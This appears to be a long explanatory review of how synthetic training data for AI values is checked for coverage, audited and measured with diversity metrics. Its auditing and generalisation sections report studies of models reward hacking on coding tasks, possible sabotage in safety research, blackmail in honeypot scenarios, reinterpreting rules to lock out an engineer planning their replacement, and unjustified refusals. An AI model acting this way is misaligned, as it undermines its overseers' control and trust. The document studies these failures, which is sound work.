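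Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that neither the classifier nor the right answer changes abruptly between similar inputs. If the classifier is right on a synthetic input, it is then also right on any real input close enough to that one. This assumption is doubtful for values, because changing a few words, such as those in the letting agency's instruction to its assistant, can reverse the right response.

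For their realistic experiments, Odunlami and colleagues used four generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears, producing 32,200 images. They then deliberately built a bad classifier by training it on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted ones. It was wrong on at most 0.5% of the generated images and on 99.25% of the real ones. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. When they trained 90 networks normally, on generated images alone, those with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on real ones. So the theory shows that synthetic tests can't rule out severe failure on real data, but normally trained networks typically did far better than that worst case.

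The strict definition of overlap is also too demanding to guide data design. Another network could tell the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the two distributions barely overlapped, even though both sets showed the same animals. Synthetic conversations probably also differ from real ones in style, but it matters more to a developer whether the data includes the circumstances that determine the right response.

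Checkervarty provides evidence from text, though again from probes. The experiment left one kind of conversation out of the training data, tested the probe on that kind, and measured how much of the full dataset's benefit remained:

| What the probe detects | Benefit that remains (generated training data) | Benefit that remains (real training data) |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 95% | 95% |
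| Harmful replies | 90% | 76% |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | About two thirds | 51% |

A missing kind of conversation hardly mattered for detecting high stakes but mattered a lot for instruction-following, so some empty categories are more serious than others.

### Auditing the trained model

After training, a developer can look for coverage gaps by testing the model's behavior. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates this testing with three models. An auditor creates a scenario and simulates the user and the tools, the target is the model being tested, and a judge scores the resulting transcript.

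Some failures take several turns to appear. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on conversations with a single user message, then had an auditor spend five turns trying to make it violate a given trait. Before each turn, the auditor chose whether to raise the pressure, lower it or try something else. The researchers describe some violations as "close to invisible single-turn". For example, a model can't give in to pushback if the conversation ends after its first reply. Checking the training data against a plan that includes only single-turn conversations would never reveal this gap.

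Even five turns may not be enough. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a set of ordinary chats, removed the examples they predicted would cause misbehaviour, trained GPT-4.1 on the rest and audited it with Petri. Any reduction in concerning behaviour appeared only in the longest audits, of 30 turns, and the overall improvement was within the margin of error.

Grouping the failures by facet makes them easier to interpret. In this invented example, an auditor runs 250 conversations in each of four situations:

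| Situation | Training examples | Failures in 250 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Reads files, a person approves | 4,000 | 3 |
| Reads files, nobody checks | 3,000 | 5 |
| Edits records, a person approves | 3,000 | 4 |
| Edits records, nobody checks | 0 | 28 |

The overall failure rate is 4%, but it is 11% (28 failures) in the one situation without training examples, so that situation is probably a coverage gap. If it had only four failures, good behaviour would probably have carried over from the other situations. If the 28 failures had occurred in a situation with 3,000 examples, the developer should check what those examples teach before adding more like them.

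Such comparisons need evenly spread audits, whereas a search for failures concentrates on whatever seems to produce them. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search tool called SURF, which combines up to five features of a prompt, such as "is in Russian" or "restricts the answer to yes or no", and has a model write prompts with those features. A judge scores the answers, and features that accompany bad answers become more likely to be used in the next round. In a search for unjustified refusals, all 75 of the final results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were failures, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily the search found failures, not how often users would encounter them.

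OpenAI estimates the latter by simulating deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take the opening of a real conversation, have the new model write the next reply, and check the replies for misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted how failure trends would change in 92% of cases. Developers without their own traffic can start from WildChat, where OpenAI found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual failure rates. The method can reveal a facet that nobody had listed, but only in situations that people already bring to a model, so it would miss the case of the AI that runs a town's water supply.

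Audit scores also depend heavily on the auditor's materials. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, which here meant cheating on impossible coding tasks, and scored it from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor a real codebase cut the average score for one pair of auditor and target from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving it transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour raised another pair's score from 1.7 to 6.1, and showing it only the abstract of a paper about a related test produced most of the same rise. The target's training was the same throughout, so a developer who changed the auditor's materials between situations could mistake the resulting change in scores for a coverage gap.

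The audit can also have gaps. When Slater and colleagues tested whether models comply with harmful instructions, safeguards blocked one of their two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol, in two of the three conditions. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of good coverage. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found no sabotage by three Claude models in simulated safety research, but cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The institute plans to test a wider range of scenarios.

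### Why a failure doesn't prove a gap

A model can misbehave in a situation that the data covers well if the example responses are bad, the reward favours the wrong conduct, or the model lacks a skill. Google DeepMind had to distinguish models that refused to take a harmful action from models that had forgotten how to use tools, since both look safe in a test where the harm requires a tool.

Murray and colleagues traced one failure to training examples that were individually correct. The training data for Tülu 3, an open model, included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with answers that corrected it. The trained model also denied the true premise that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When they retrained models on different mixtures, adding true-premise questions and removing false-premise ones both reduced the failure,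 so the cause was the balance between the two. A developer who noticed only that adding questions worked would have misdescribed the problem as a gap in coverage.

A better test trains several copies of the model from the same starting point:

| Copy | Training data | Result that would indicate a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original data | Fails in the suspect situation |
| B | Original data plus examples of that situation | Fails much less |
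| C | Original data plus as many examples of situations it already covers | Fails about as often as A |
| D | Original data without the examples suspected of teaching the failure | Fails about as often as A |

Copy C rules out the possibility that extra training of any kind would have helped, and copy D tests the explanation that applied to Tülu 3. The test scenarios should come from item models that the new examples didn't use. Otherwise, copy B may have learned only a template.

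*SimTrace* (2026) illustrates the comparison between A and B in a very different field, predicting what online shoppers will click on. A model trained on limited real data got none of the 40 cases right in which the shopper chose a suggested search term. It usually predicted the search box or search button instead, which were common in its data. Adding synthetic data with more kinds of interaction raised this to 22, and the model did no worse on the search box. *SimTrace* also reports signs that the model generalised to targets in neither dataset, such as a product's scent, after seeing related ones such as flavour. Copy B could likewise improve because the new examples resemble the suspect situation, so the developer still has to check which of their features caused the improvement.

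### When one model family does everything

All of these checks can miss gaps if one family of models writes the training data, the reference conversations and the audit scenarios. A situation that those models never produce will be missing from all three, so neighbour coverage could be close to perfect despite the gap.

One model or process often fills several roles. Google DeepMind used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write and critique the data for Gemini 3 Flash. In the main experiments by Kissane and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge, although they repeated parts of the work with other models. *CoverSynth* (2026), a method for generating test questions for search systems, reports covering different kinds of user better than competing methods do, but its own process also produced the list of users.

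An artificial reference set can be badly wrong. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a search system in which a language model can expand the user's query before the search. Tests with synthetic queries implied that more than 90% of queries needed expansion, but the figure for real queries from the same system was 27.8%. Real queries averaged seven words, while the synthetic ones were longer and used a richer vocabulary that matched the articles being searched less well.

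A method that ecologists use to count animals can estimate how many gaps remain undiscovered, but shared blind spots distort the estimate. Suppose one model lists 40 kinds of situation missing from a dataset, another lists 30, and 20 are on both lists, so together they have found 50. If the lists are independent, the second model found half of the first one's 40, so its 30 are probably about half of all the gaps. That puts the total at about 60, with about 10 still undiscovered. But if the models are close relatives, 29 of the second model's 30 might also be on the first one's list. They would then have found 41 gaps, and the same calculation would give a total of about 41, so the search would look complete only because the two lists are nearly the same.

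Using different model families for different roles helps. Slater and colleagues chose their three judges from families not used as auditors or targets. This guards against a judge favouring its own family's style, but the judges score only the scenarios the auditor wrote. For finding gaps, it is more important that the auditor and the reference set come from elsewhere. Even then, models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so real conversations, incident reports and interviews with people who do the work are more independent sources.

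These sources no longer provide an independent check once the developer feeds them to the generator. A dataset written to imitate 5,000 real conversations will contain a close match for nearly all of them, even if it misses other situations. The developer should therefore set aside some of the real material before generation begins and use it only for checking.

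## Diversity metrics: what they measure and whether they track what matters

Real conversations and expert reviewers are expensive, so developers often summarise a dataset with a diversity metric, a number that measures how different its examples are from one another. Developers can compute most of these metrics from the dataset alone, so they are easy to update after every round of generation, but they don't reflect which situations the developer wanted to cover.

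### Metrics based on wording

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. N-gram diversity is the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number. For example, "the tenant called the agency and the tenant called the police" contains ten two-word runs, of which seven are distinct, so it scores 0.7. The score usually falls as a dataset grows, because longer texts reuse more phrases, so comparisons are fair only between datasets of similar length.

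The compression ratio is the size of a text file divided by its size after compression with a standard program. Repeated strings compress well, so a high ratio means low diversity. The 24,000 letting-agency scenarios, which all come from one template, would have a very high ratio. If a language model reworded each of them, the ratio would fall sharply, but the scenarios would still contain only 24 combinations of the features that matter.

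Metrics of this kind can also rank the same texts in opposite orders. Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSynth*, compared financial texts of similar length from several sources. Some came from a fixed prompt template, and others from their own method, in which one language model writes prompts for several others. These are three of their seven metrics:

| Source | Compression ratio (lower is more diverse) | Distinct single words (higher is more diverse) | Rarity of words (higher is more diverse) |
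|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | 3.67 | 0.020 | 8.56 |
| MetaSynth | 3.15 | 0.039 | 8.92 |
| Web pages | 2.74 | 0.062 | 8.13 |
| Wikipedia | 2.61 | 0.105 | 8.31 |

The first two metrics rank web pages and Wikipedia as the most varied, while the third ranks them as the least. MetaSynth's documents score as more varied than the template's on all three, and training results fit that ranking. Further training on MetaSynth's documents improved the open model Mistral 7B on financial and biomedical tests, while training on a mixture of template and real documents made it slightly worse.

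### The Vendi score

Ecologists measure the diversity of a forest by its effective number of species. Four equally common species give a diversity of 4, and a forest that is nearly all oak has a diversity only slightly above 1. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extend this idea to data that nobody has sorted into species. The developer chooses a similarity function, which gives 1 for identical examples and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones. The similarities between all *n* examples form a matrix *K*, and the score is

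Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*. These are never negative and always add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of different species. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, prove that if the examples fall into wholly dissimilar types, the nonzero eigenvalues are exactly the shares of those types.

With four equally common types, each share is 1/4 and the score is exp(log 4) = 4. If the types are recipes, poems, travel plans and football, replacing one of them with an agent editing medical records with nobody checking leaves the score at 4.

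Now suppose that 10,000 conversations are all of one type, which gives a score of 1. The developer replaces 300 of them with three critical types, 100 conversations each. The shares are now 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and the sum in the formula is

−0.97 log 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log 0.01 ≈ 0.168

so the score is e^0.168 ≈ 1.18. Replacing 400 conversations with a single harmless topic would have raised it by the same amount. Splitting the data equally between two harmless topics would have raised it to 2.

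The score can even fall when a developer fills a gap. For example, a chat dataset with 100 equally common, wholly dissimilar types of conversation scores 100. Suppose the developer notices that tool use is missing and replaces a tenth of the data, taken evenly from all the types, with near-identical tool-use conversations from one template. The score drops to about 87. The drop correctly reflects how repetitive the new conversations are, but a developer who chose between the two datasets by score would keep the one with no tool use.

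A better formula can't solve this problem. If we change which of the types is critical, a dataset's coverage may change completely, but the similarities between its examples stay the same, and so does any score calculated from them alone. A score without a target therefore cannot measure coverage.

### Making rare types count

Some metrics have a setting that controls how much rare types count. Pasarkar and Dieng generalise the Vendi score to

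(Σ λᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

where *q* is called the order. The ordinary score is the limit as *q* approaches 1. Lower orders give more weight to rare types, and at infinite order only the largest eigenvalue counts.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, propose a metric called DCScore, which treats each example as its own category and measures how easily a classifier could tell it from the rest:

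DCScore = Σᵢ exp(*K*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*K*ᵢⱼ/τ)

The setting τ, called the temperature, controls how sharply the metric separates similar examples. DCScore is also cheaper to compute than the general form of the Vendi score because it doesn't require eigenvalues. Applying both formulas to the two small examples gives these results:

| Metric | Four equal types | Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
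| Vendi score, order 0.1 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Vendi score, order 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.65 |
| Vendi score, order 1 | 4.00 | 1.18 |
| Vendi score, infinite order | 4.00 | 1.03 |
| DCScore, temperature 0.1 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| DCScore, temperature 1 | 1.90 | 1.07 |

An order or temperature low enough to count every rare type of conversation also tends to count every small difference between conversations of a common type. The table does not show this because it assumes that conversations of the same type are identical, which they never are in real data.

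Pasarkar and Dieng saw this in computer simulations of a small molecule. They removed one of the molecule's shapes, which made up about 1% of the samples, and recalculated the scores. The scores at orders 0.5 and 1 changed significantly, while those at very low and very high orders barely changed. So order 0.1, which does well in the table, can miss a rare type when the common types vary a lot internally, as types of conversation do.

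If half of the responses in a dataset are identical under the chosen similarity function, the infinite-order score can't exceed 2, however varied the other half is. The score could therefore help reveal a template artifact, such as Google DeepMind's data in which the model always asked for clarification, provided the similarity function treats those requests as alike.

### Choosing what to compare

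The most common similarity function compares embeddings from a sentence encoder. Encoders often give unrelated texts a fairly high similarity. If each pair of the four equal types had a similarity of 0.8, the score would be only 1.8. The score is therefore not a literal count of situations, and scores are comparable only when they use the same encoder.

A developer who has labelled the data by facet can use the share of matching labels as the similarity between two conversations. Suppose four conversations are set in either a bank or a hospital, and a person either checks the model's work or doesn't. If each of the four combinations appears once, the Vendi score is 2.83. If the person checks the work in both bank conversations and in neither hospital conversation, the score is 2. In both cases, the average difference between conversations is 0.5 and each facet value appears twice. The Vendi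 score therefore drops when the two facets always occur together, a problem that those simpler summaries miss and category trees often hide.

The result also depends on which part of an example the developer compares. Zhu and colleagues call the parts whose variety affects the trained model "diversity-sensitive components". When a model learns to classify film reviews as positive or negative, for instance, variety in the reviews matters but variety in the labels doesn't. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking synthetic data about agents, calculates separate Vendi scores for instructions, sequences of tool calls and final outputs.

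Scoring each part of the data separately would suit value training data well. In Anthropic's original harmlessness environments, the requests would have scored well for diversity, but the system prompts would have scored very low. Google DeepMind's clarification data had varied questions but repetitive responses.

### Comparing what examples teach

A gradient describes how training on an example would adjust a model's parameters. Examples with similar gradients teach similar things even if their wording differs. Lu and colleagues explained the spread of refusals in the same way. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) use this idea to define a metric called G-Vendi. They calculate each example's gradient on a small existing model, compress it to 1,024 numbers, and compute the Vendi score, using the dot product of the scaled gradients to measure similarity.

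To test the metric, they generated 1.5 million synthetic examples for each of two tasks, mathematics and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then trained more than 300 models on subsets of the same few sizes but varying diversity, and tested the models on seven unfamiliar benchmarks per task. These are the rank correlations between diversity and performance for subsets of the largest size (a correlation of 1 would mean that the metric put the datasets in exactly the right order):

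| Metric | Mathematics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Variety of reasoning skills, labelled by a language model | 0.81 | Not tested |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Variety of two-word runs | 0.74 | 0.66 |

All four metrics predicted performance to some extent, but in a second experiment the metric based on embeddings ranked the worse dataset higher. Jung and colleagues generated one set of mathematics problems from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas (descriptions of fictional people, which the generator used for inspiration), and another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 training problems from each, the model trained on the first set scored 55 on the unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 38 for the model trained on the second. G-Vendi was higher for the first set, at 63 to 52. The Vendi score on embeddings was higher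 for the second set, at 24.5 to 22.0, because its topics and phrasing were more varied.

Developers of value training data could easily make the same mistake. Placing one tool-use template in 5,000 industries is much like giving 100 mathematics problems to 10,000 personas, because it changes the setting but not the choice the model has to make.

### Other evidence that diversity predicts performance

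*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores to compare a synthetic dataset with a reference set. Fidelity is high if each synthetic example is close to some reference example. Diversity is high if spreading the synthetic examples across the whole reference set would require little extra movement. Suppose half the reference examples are at position 0 and half at position 10, and all the synthetic ones are at 0. Fidelity is perfect, but half of the synthetic examples would have to move 10 units to match the reference set, an average of 5 units per example. Dividing that average by the average distance between two random reference examples, also 5, gives 1, so the diversity score is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. If the synthetic examples were split evenly between the two positions, the diversity score would be 1.

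They tested these scores on seven synthetic versions of GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. All seven were about the same size, but the share of original problems that the generator wrote variations on ranged from 0.1% to 10%. They then trained a small model on each version. The diversity score correlated at 0.973 with the models' accuracy on GSM8K's test questions. The correlation for fidelity was −0.670, which was not statistically significant.

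The 0.973 correlation comes from only seven datasets, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.82 to above 0.99. A bigger problem is that the datasets differed mainly in how many original problems they used, so any metric that rises with that number would have correlated strongly with accuracy. The reference set also came from the same source as the test questions. The result therefore supports measuring data against a relevant target more than it supports using a diversity score without one.

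In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) asked when it is safe to judge synthetic examples one at a time. They built groups of examples that had the same average individual value but came from different numbers of topic clusters, from 1 to 20. They then measured each group's joint value by training a model with and without it, and found that the joint values varied widely. In one comparison on reasoning tasks, choosing groups by joint value gave an average accuracy of 35.2%, compared with 33.5% for choosing by individual value and 34.2% for choosing at random.

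The variety of gradients within a group of examples predicted how far the group's joint value would differ from the average of the examples' individual values, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.63. The Vendi score reached 0.48 at best, and the compression ratio 0.57. This means that scoring examples separately, as Anthropic's published process does at the end, is least reliable when the examples would push the model in many different directions. The correlations don't show that more diverse groups were better.

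Most of the improvement from using joint value in pretraining appeared in models' free-text responses, and very little appeared on multiple-choice tests. A developer who evaluates values with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss a difference that matters in conversation.

### Selecting data relative to a target

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, build the target into the calculation. Their coverage measure is easiest to follow when the kinds of situation have nothing in common. What remains uncovered is then roughly

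Σ *w*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of a kind of situation in the target and *n*ᵢ is the number of examples of it so far. Suppose chat has a weight of 0.9 and 900 examples, and tool use has a weight of 0.1 and 10 examples. One more tool-use example reduces the sum about 800 times as much as one more chat example. An example of something with no weight in the target doesn't reduce it at all, although it might raise a Vendi score. With room for 1,000 conversations, the sum is smallest at 750 for chat and 250 for tool use, the same division that did best in the earlier example of diminishing returns.

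The method works with patterns in a model's internal representations, so nobody has to label the examples. It takes its target from a probe set, a small collection of real examples with trusted answers. The method also estimates whether training on each synthetic example, including its response, would reduce the model's loss on the probe set. It shortlists examples by this estimate, picks the one that adds the most coverage, and repeats until it has enough.

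Ba and colleagues tried this on 4,096 synthetic mathematics solutions, about a third of which had not been verified as correct. They selected 128, trained a small mathematics model on them, and tested it on 1,024 held-out GSM8K questions. Accuracy was 87.3% for the full method and 85.2% for coverage alone. The competing methods, which included the Vendi score and G-Vendi, reached at most 86.1%. The full method's lead over the best of them was about 13 questions. With 512 solutions instead of 128, that lead disappeared, but the lead over coverage alone grew to 3 points.

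That second comparison matters for value training data because an example can cover exactly the right situation and still do harm if its response is bad. Ba and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that if the real data contains nothing from some part of the target, we can't tell from the synthetic answers there whether they are systematically wrong. The solution is to get some trusted answers for that part. For values, this would mean asking experts to write or approve a few responses for every critical kind of situation, including those that only the model's future users will encounter.

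A target-based method still gives no weight to situations missing from its probe set, so it won't select examples to cover them. A narrow probe set can also distort the selection. In Jiao and Xiong's experiments, one method greedily picked the examples whose gradients best matched a reference set of 128. The groups it picked had high value on that reference set but were the least diverse, and the models trained on them were comparatively weak at writing free text.

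### Evidence from safety and value data

Nearly all of these studies use mathematics, general reasoning or ordinary web text. No published study seems to have correlated any of these metrics with the behavior of models trained on value data. Ba and colleagues caution that their experiments don't show that the method is suitable for safety-critical uses.

The nearest evidence is about guard models, which read another model's output and flag misbehaviour. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests whether training a guard model on more kinds of failure helps it detect a kind it wasn't trained on. It compares guard models trained on several extra kinds at once against a combination of guard models each trained on one extra kind. Greater variety consistently improved detection of scheming but made little difference, or did harm, on some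 other test sets. Recognising misbehaviour is a different task from behaving well, so this result isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that more diverse safety data always generalises better.

The way G-Vendi is calculated also gives reason to doubt that its success in mathematics will carry over to value training data. This data often needs contrasting pairs, such as the harmful and similar-sounding harmless requests in Liu and colleagues' experiments on shortcuts. But G-Vendi treats a direction and its reverse as the same, so two examples that push a model in exactly opposite directions score 1, the same as two copies of one example. Two unrelated examples would score 2. Real contrasting pairs are unlikely to be exact opposites, and nobody seems to have measured how close they come. Until someone does, a developer who uses G-Vendi to remove redundant examples should check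 that it isn't removing one example from each of these pairs.

G-Vendi's rationale also assumes that the developer doesn't know the target, so all possible targets count equally. A developer with a constitution and a list of dangerous situations already knows a lot about the target.

### Validating a metric for value training data

Räisä and colleagues argue that a metric should measure something useful in itself, give interpretable information about how two datasets differ, or correlate with something useful that is hard to measure directly. It should also stay the same under changes that don't affect the quality of the data. A developer can turn these requirements into three tests.

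A developer can test a diversity metric by removing a known kind of situation from the data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations involve an agent that edits records with nobody checking. The developer replaces them with 100 more conversations of the common kinds and recalculates the score. For comparison, they also replace 100 randomly chosen conversations in the same way, perhaps 200 times. If the score after the targeted removal falls within the range of the scores from the random replacements, the metric can't detect this gap.

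The developer should repeat the test with several situations, because some are much easier to detect than others. Wang, Manole and colleagues found that their diversity score rose steadily as they added topics, in all ten collections they tried. But their topics were academic fields and categories of Wikipedia articles, which encoders separate much more easily than situations that differ in oversight. The developer should also try thinning out a situation gradually. Räisä and colleagues test metrics both by deleting clusters of data one at a time and by shrinking several clusters at once, and the shrinking test resembles the case where a situation is present but too rare.

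One way to test whether a metric measures the diversity of situations is to have a language model rewrite every conversation with new names, phrasing and tone, while keeping the same facet values and the same right response. The metric's score should hardly change. Metrics based on n-grams or compression will almost certainly fail this test, since they measure only wording. They can still be useful for finding repetitive phrasing, but they shouldn't be used to judge coverage.

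*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes four datasets that would suit this test, although it uses them for another purpose. All four contain the same harmful requests. In the first, every response is the same refusal. The second uses ten stock refusals, the third uses a language model's own safe responses, and the fourth rewrites those in ten styles, such as witty or poetic. Because the situations are the same in all four, a diversity score that rises from the first dataset to the fourth reflects the style and content of the responses.

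The metric should still respond to small edits that matter, such as a change in the letting agency's instruction to its assistant. If rewriting the tenant's greeting changes the score more than changing that instruction does, the metric is unsuitable for choosing value training data.

To test whether a diversity metric predicts behaviour in held-out situations, the developer generates perhaps 30 datasets of equal size, trains a copy of the same model on each, and measures how often each copy misbehaves in situations that none of the datasets contains. The diversity of situations, topics and wording should vary independently across the datasets. If all three kinds of diversity increase together, every metric will seem to work, which is the weakness of the study with seven versions of GSM8K.

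Even thirty datasets give only a rough answer, because an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73. The model must also misbehave often enough for differences between datasets to show, so a model that has already had most of its safety training may be a poor choice. The developer should compare the metric with a simple count of how many combinations of facet values each dataset contains. If the count predicts behaviour equally well, it is the better tool, because counting also shows which combinations are missing.

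A metric could pass the first two tests and fail the third. It might correctly detect that a situation is missing from the dataset when the model would already behave well in that situation, because training on other situations carried over. The metric would then accurately measure what the dataset contains but be a poor guide to what to generate next.

### When the metric becomes the target

Even a metric that passes all three tests may stop being informative once a developer uses it to choose data, a problem often called Goodhart's law. If a generator produces thousands of candidates and the developer keeps those that raise the score most, the selection will favour any feature that raises the score, even if it adds no new situations.

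Wang, Maddi and colleagues show how easily such tricks can raise diversity scores. They hid random words in instructions to an agent and had a language model fill in the blanks. The more words they hid, the higher the scores rose and the less the data resembled the original. They also took a dataset in which some types of tourist attraction were rare and swapped in keywords for those types. Diversity rose from 0.48 to 0.65 on their scale. But the share of examples whose tool calls and outputs still fulfilled the instructions fell from 100% to 82%, because a request for sporting attractions might now lead to a question about museums.

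*Prismatic Synthesis* is evidence that optimising a metric doesn't always spoil it. Jung and colleagues group existing examples by gradient, generate new ones, and keep only those that fall into the sparsest groups. This directly raises gradient diversity, yet their mathematics models kept improving as the dataset grew towards a million examples. Data generated with personas did better below about 5,000 examples, but its gains ended much sooner. Jung and colleagues also discarded problems on which repeated solutions disagreed, which prevented the method from filling sparse groups with nonsense.

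The objection therefore seems right about metrics that rewording can raise, and less serious for metrics close to what the model learns. But in mathematics, a convenient way to check quality is to see whether several solutions agree on an answer. Several responses to an ethical dilemma could agree and all be wrong in the same way, so a similar filter for value data would need to use the constitution and some expert review.

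A generator can exploit a list of empty categories, though less easily than a single score. If told to produce scenarios with no oversight, it might add "nobody will check this" to ordinary chats in which oversight makes no difference. The count for that category would rise, but the model trained on the data would learn little about working unobserved. Developers can guard against this by auditing the data with a different metric from the one that guided generation, and by holding out some situations so that they don't influence which data developers select.

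## How far training reaches beyond the situations in the data

A gap in the data does little harm if the model behaves well in the missing situation anyway. A new nurse doesn't need a separate lesson about each relative who might ask to read a patient's notes, because she knows why the notes are confidential. If models learned in the same way, developers could spend less effort on covering situations and more on teaching principles. The argument for doing so has four premises:

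1. The right conduct in most situations follows from a fairly small number of principles and the reasons for them.
2. Training text can make a model adopt a principle, rather than just memorise answers or recite the principle.
3. A model that has adopted a principle acts on it in situations unlike those in its training data.
4. Later training leaves the principle in place.

Several groups tested parts of this argument in 2026, and their results conflict.

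### Explanations and subrules

The first premise doesn't hold for every rule. Baines and colleagues set their main experiments in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a charter. When several crews qualify, the voyage goes to the crew with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lowest registry rank. Someone who had never read the clause about deferrals couldn't work it out from the others. A developer's rule about the age at which a user counts as an adult can't be worked out from other rules either, so the data has to state it.

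Principles such as honesty are more useful, because the reason for a rule often settles cases that the rule doesn't mention. Li and colleagues tested whether such reasons help more than extra detail. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the version with explanations. They trained copies of two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 32B, on documents about each spec and then on example conversations, using the same amount of text for every spec. The test scenarios resembled the blackmail scenario.

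Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. Explanations did better against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

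For instance, an agent with a rule about protecting company data could use that rule as an excuse to lock out the engineer who plans to replace the agent. Explaining the rule's purpose makes this reading hard to defend, while a subrule blocks it only if somebody thought to write one for that case. Length can't explain the difference between the two longer specs. But subrules helped too, as we would expect if covering more cases also works. None of the three specs combined subrules with explanations.

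### Teaching the reason behind an ambiguous example

The second premise is that training text can make a model adopt a principle. Li and colleagues tested part of this premise. They wrote two specs, one that justifies a preference for cream cheese by affordability and another that justifies it by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then trained both on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the other copy gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture.

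Since the conversations were identical, the documents must have caused the difference. But documents that praise American things might make a model more pro-American even without the cheese. Baines and colleagues separated these two effects by repeating the experiment on six open models and calculating

(*T*₁₁ − *T*₀₁) − (*T*₁₀ − *T*₀₀)

where *T* is how strongly the model shows the value. The first subscript is 1 if the model trained on the documents, and the second is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations. The result is positive if the documents have a larger effect when the conversations follow them, as they should if the model is using the documents to interpret the conversations.

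Baines and colleagues tested two values in six models. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama scored +0.16 for the American value and −0.04 for affordability. In three models, training on the American documents alone produced stronger pro-American views than training on both the documents and the cheese conversations. Baines and colleagues ran each condition only once and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring code, while Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. So the original result may well be right for the model Li and colleagues used, but a developer can't count on the same effect in another model.

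A model can also learn to describe a principle without acting on it. Google DeepMind asked its versions of Gemini 3 Flash open-ended questions, such as which principles should guide a language model, and counted how many of the intended traits the models named. Training on documents improved these answers much more than training on conversations did. But the early versions that could name the traits didn't reliably show them in conversation.

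Kutasov and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained models on different collections of documents about Claude's constitution, and the models that recalled its contents best also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. However, the collections differed in size, so more training could have improved recall and behavior separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

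### Better reasoning in the example responses

Anthropic's work on the blackmail problem provides the strongest evidence that reasons matter. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the test. They generated honeypot scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant had resisted the temptation, according to a judge model. Average misbehaviour across scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime fell from 22% to only 15%, although every training example showed the right choice in a very similar situation. Selecting responses with the preference model Anthropic used in training at the time worked even less well, probably because that model was poor at judging conduct in these scenes.

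The researchers then improved the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt while generating them, for example to be transparent, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation, but now it explained why. In one transcript, it reasons that altering performance data would be falsifying records, and plans to object openly to the unfair measure its employers are using to judge it. Without the instruction, an assistant working for a boat repair business merely lists the chance to sabotage a rival among the other facts of its situation.

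With the best instruction, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the improvement didn't come from extra data. Increasing the dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%.

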